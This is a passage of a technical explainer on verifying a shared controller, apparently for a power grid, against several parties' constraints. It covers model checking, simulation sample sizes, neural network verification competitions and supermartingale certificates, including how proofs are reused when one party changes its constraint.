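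Requests in temporal logic also become easier to separate. Each needs a product with its own automaton only, so twenty two-state automata give twenty chains of twice the original size, instead of one chain up to a million times as large. A single long formula can still take a lot of computation to check. Baier and colleagues note that checking a Markov chain against a formula in linear temporal logic is PSPACE-complete. To find small parts of a chain that prove such a claim, they use automata that accept each sequence of events in at most one way. This takes exponential space in the worst case, whereas earlier methods needed doubly exponential space.

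### Work that the constraints can share

For discounted utilities, most of the computation is the same for every party. If $\rho_i$ lists party $i$'s expected utility in each state under the policy, its values $v_i$ satisfy

$$(I - \gamma P)\,v_i = \rho_i,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Only the right-hand side depends on the party. The checker can therefore factorise the matrix once, which means writing it as a product of two triangular matrices, and reuse the factors. With 1,000 states and no special structure, factorising takes about 670 million arithmetic operations, and each party then adds about 2 million. A hundred parties need about 870 million operations in total, compared with 67 billion if the checker starts afresh each time.

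If the parties care only about one agreed starting state, the checker needs even less computation. It computes the policy's occupancy measure once, and each party's value is then a weighted sum of the measure's entries. In the battery example, the Nash policy recharges the battery for about 4.44 discounted evenings. If the battery's owner joins the talks and says that each recharge causes wear worth 0.2, the checker needs only one multiplication to find the expected wear, about 0.89.

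Constraints can also share parts of their formulas. If every region's constraint begins "unless the main cable is down", the checker can label the states where the cable is down and reuse those labels for every region. Some constraints need no separate check because others imply them. The whole grid can't collapse without blacking out the north, so proving that the north's blackout risk is below 1% also proves that the risk of a grid collapse is below 1%.

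### Scoring every constraint on the same runs

A chain may be too large for linear equations but still easy to simulate. The parties can then run the controller many times in the world model and score each run against every constraint. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how misleading the averages can be. If each of $N$ independent runs gets a score between 0 and 1, the chance that the average is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. With $n$ constraints, the chance that any average is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $n$ times this. To keep it below $\delta$, the parties need

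$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2n/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, and the number of constraints appears only inside a logarithm. The middle column below shows how many runs estimate every probability to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence in all the estimates together.

| Constraints | Runs to estimate each to within 0.01 | Clean runs to put each risk below one in a million |
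|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26,500 | 4.6 million |
| 10 | 38,000 | 6.9 million |
| 1,000 | 61,000 | 11.5 million |
| 1,000,000 | 95,600 | 18.4 million |

So if a million households each had their own limit on outages, the parties would need less than four times as many runs as for one household. Scoring the runs would still take time, but usually much less per constraint than simulating a winter. The parties must fix the controller before the runs begin, or include every controller they might have picked in the count of constraints.

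Some constraints don't fit this method. For example, no finite run can show that every outage eventually ends, so the parties would have to add a deadline. A finite run can, however, approximate a discounted total. With a discount factor of 0.9 and at most one unit of utility per evening, stopping after 66 evenings leaves out less than 0.01 of a maximum total of 10.

Rare harms are the main problem, because estimating a risk to within one in a million by Hoeffding's formula would take about 2.6 trillion runs. Requiring every run to be free of failures, as in the earlier test for collapse, takes far fewer. If the risk per run is $p$, the chance of $N$ clean runs is about $e^{-pN}$, so showing that the risk is below one in a million takes 3 million clean runs for 95% confidence and 4.6 million for 99%.

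But a safe controller can easily fail this test. Suppose each of ten limits is one in a million, and the controller's true risk for each is one in ten million. The required 6.9 million runs would produce about seven failures on average across the ten limits, so the controller has about a one in a thousand chance of passing. The parties could allow a few failures, but would then need more runs to be equally confident.

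Knowing how a failure happens can reduce the number of runs. If the world model allows the grid to collapse only in an ice storm, and these storms hit one winter in a thousand, the parties can simulate only winters with ice storms. They then have to show that the risk of collapse in those winters is below one in a thousand, which takes about 4,600 clean runs. But the other limits may depend on heatwaves or cyberattacks, so each may need its own set of runs.

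### Controllers that are neural networks

A neural controller adds little difficulty when a program can list all the states. The program runs the network once in each state, records the probabilities of the actions, and gets an ordinary Markov chain. Checking is harder when the state includes continuous quantities, such as voltages and line temperatures, because the checker has to prove a property of the network's output for infinitely many inputs.

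Many networks consist of neurons that pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. For any one pattern of positive and negative inputs to the neurons, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse, but each additional neuron can double the number of patterns. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test problems with networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 neurons, which allows up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $10^{90}$.

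Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, note that verifying neural networks is NP-complete. One of the 2025 competition's benchmarks illustrates the difficulty by turning a logical formula into a network whose inputs stand for true-or-false variables and whose output reaches 1 only if the inputs make the formula true. A program that could quickly verify any network could therefore quickly determine whether any such formula can be made true.

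The leading programs compute bounds instead of going through all the patterns. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two neurons, one that receives $x$ and one that receives $-x$, and $x$ is between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so the simplest upper bound on the sum is 2. If the programs split the problem at $x = 0$, one neuron always outputs zero in each half, and the bound falls to the true maximum, 1. They split only where their bounds are too loose to settle the question.

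How far this method reaches depends on the size of the network and on how many inputs the claim covers. Three benchmarks from 2025 give an idea of the range:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Claim to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | slightly changing some pixels doesn't change the label |
| Power-flow predictor | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | predictions roughly respect the grid's limits when demand is close to a known case |
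| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | safety conditions hold everywhere in the state space |

The power-flow benchmark is the closest to the regions' problem. Its four types of constraint require power to balance at every junction and lines, generators and voltages to stay within their limits. But it checks only single predictions near one pattern of demand. A guarantee for a controller has to cover every situation the controller might meet and the effects of its decisions over time. The certificates in the last row do this, but only for tiny networks.

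α,β-CROWN, the program that won the 2025 competition, settled 2,575 problems on the main benchmarks, 1,493 by proof and the rest by finding a counterexample. Three of the seven programs together gave 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although 55 of these came from one program that relies on sampling. Kaulen and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require programs to supply proofs that others can check.

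*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same program won again in 2026. The organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples, because the old tolerance for small errors could have let two contradictory answers both count as correct. A counterexample's input now has to meet the stated limits exactly. If its output misses them by a tiny margin, it still earns full points, but it can't be used to penalise a program that claims to have a proof. The competition also adopted a new format that can express claims involving several uses of one network. The regions would need this format to require, for instance, that swapping their demands swaps the controller's decisions.

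Sasaki and colleagues report on a companion event in which programs check a controller and the system it controls together. The 12 benchmarks each had at most 12 state variables and covered between 0.4 and 40 seconds of operation. One of the four programs, CORA, took 33 seconds to prove that a small quadrotor would reach its target height and stay there over a 5-second period. CORA couldn't determine whether a spacecraft would keep to its speed limit for 40 seconds, because its bounds on the spacecraft's position and speed grew too wide to be useful, even though the simulated flights looked stable.

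The time needed to check a network can depend as much on how it was trained as on its size. For two networks of the same size that steered a robot around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to check the one with standard training and 2.3 seconds to check the one trained to cope with uncertain inputs. This is only one example, but it suggests that the parties should ask, before training begins, for a controller that is easy to verify.

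### Certificates for systems that involve chance

Unlike most of those benchmarks, a grid has random events. A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value, like a gambler's money in a game that doesn't favour them. If the gambler starts with £1 and can't go into debt, the chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1%, because otherwise their expected money would exceed £1.

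Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, use certificates based on this idea. The goal is to reach a target while avoiding unsafe states, with probability at least $\rho$. The certificate is a function $C$ that gives every state a number of at least zero and meets three conditions:

- $C$ is at most 1 in every starting state.
- $C$ is at least $1/(1-\rho)$ in every unsafe state.
- In every other state outside the target, the expected value of $C$ falls by at least some fixed amount at each step, unless $C$ has already reached $1/(1-\rho)$.

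The first two conditions make reaching an unsafe state as unlikely as the gambler reaching £100. The third also rules out wandering forever, since $C$ can't keep falling without going below zero.

Suppose a transformer's heat stress starts at level 1. Each hour it falls by one level with probability 0.9 or rises by one with probability 0.1. Level 0 is normal and level 3 destroys the transformer. Let $C$ be 0.1, 1, 8 and 64 at levels 0 to 3. From level 1, the expected next value of $C$ is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 8 = 0.89$, which is below 1. From level 2, it is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 64 = 7.3$, which is below 8. So the transformer returns to normal with probability at least $1 - 1/64$, or about 98.4%. The true figure is about 98.9%.

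For a neural controller, $C$ is usually a second neural network. One program trains it on sampled states, and a second program divides the state space into cells and uses bounds to test the conditions in each. The second program splits cells where the result is unclear and sends violations back for more training. If time runs out, the parties don't learn whether the policy meets the conditions. Dividing each variable into a hundred parts gives 10,000 cells for two variables but a trillion for six, which helps explain why the examples are small.

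*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses similar certificates for systems that change continuously in time. It covers both certifying a given controller and training the controller and certificate together. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) instead trains certificates on past runs and bounds the chance that one will fail on a new run. This guarantee is statistical, so it probably has the same weakness with rare harms as simulation.

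### Can the parties combine their proofs?

Baier and colleagues point out that the supermartingale certificates they reviewed don't handle several objectives. This matters less once the controller is fixed, because each party can have its own certificate. The proofs can be combined if they all concern the same controller, world model and starting states. However, each certificate may need its own training and checking, with no equivalent of the shared factorisation to reduce the work.

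A single certificate can sometimes cover several parties' constraints. Suppose twenty regions each require a blackout risk below 1%, and all of them lose power only when the main line fails. The checker can treat any state with a blackout in at least one region as unsafe and prove that the risk of reaching an unsafe state is below 1%, which proves every region's limit. If the regions' blackouts were independent and each had a 1% risk, the chance of at least one would be about 18%, so the single proof would fail and the parties would need separate ones.

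### When one party changes its constraint

If the controller and world model stay the same, a change to the north's constraint doesn't affect the other parties' proofs. If the north raises its minimum from 0.4 to 0.45, the checker compares the new number with the value it has already computed. If the north changes its utilities, the checker can reuse the factorised matrix or the occupancy measure. If the north makes a new temporal-logic request, the checker needs a new automaton, but only for the north.

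The parties can also reuse saved simulation runs, but if the north sees the results before it chooses its new constraint, it might pick one that the controller failed only by bad luck. To avoid this, the parties can use new runs, or list in advance every constraint that anyone might later want and count them all in $n$. The number of runs needed grows so slowly with $n$ that even a list of a million constraints is practical.

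For neural certificates, VeRecycle avoids much of the work of starting again. Suppose some part of the state space becomes unsafe, or the system might now behave differently there. If the lowest value of $C$ in that part is $c$, and $c$ is at least 1, the old certificate still guarantees a probability of

$$\min\big(\rho,\ 1 - 1/c\big).$$

If the north decides that heat level 2 is already unacceptable, $c$ is 8 and the guarantee falls from 98.4% to 87.5%, while the true probability is 90%. When $c$ is below 1, the old certificate guarantees nothing and the parties need a new one. In an example from Lutz and colleagues, a warehouse robot had a certified probability of 0.88 of moving safely between two rooms. After an obstacle made a third room unsafe, the formula gave 0.70 without new training. They report that the method reduced computation by three orders of magnitude compared with complete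 recertification.

After a limit changes, a controller that passes the new check may no longer be the one the parties would agree on. Tightening a limit that the controller still meets only removes alternatives, so a controller that was the Nash or egalitarian solution remains so, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can change. Loosening a limit can change all three solutions, because it may allow a better policy. The parties then need a new proof that the controller is optimal, unless the old proof covered every policy without relying on the limit.
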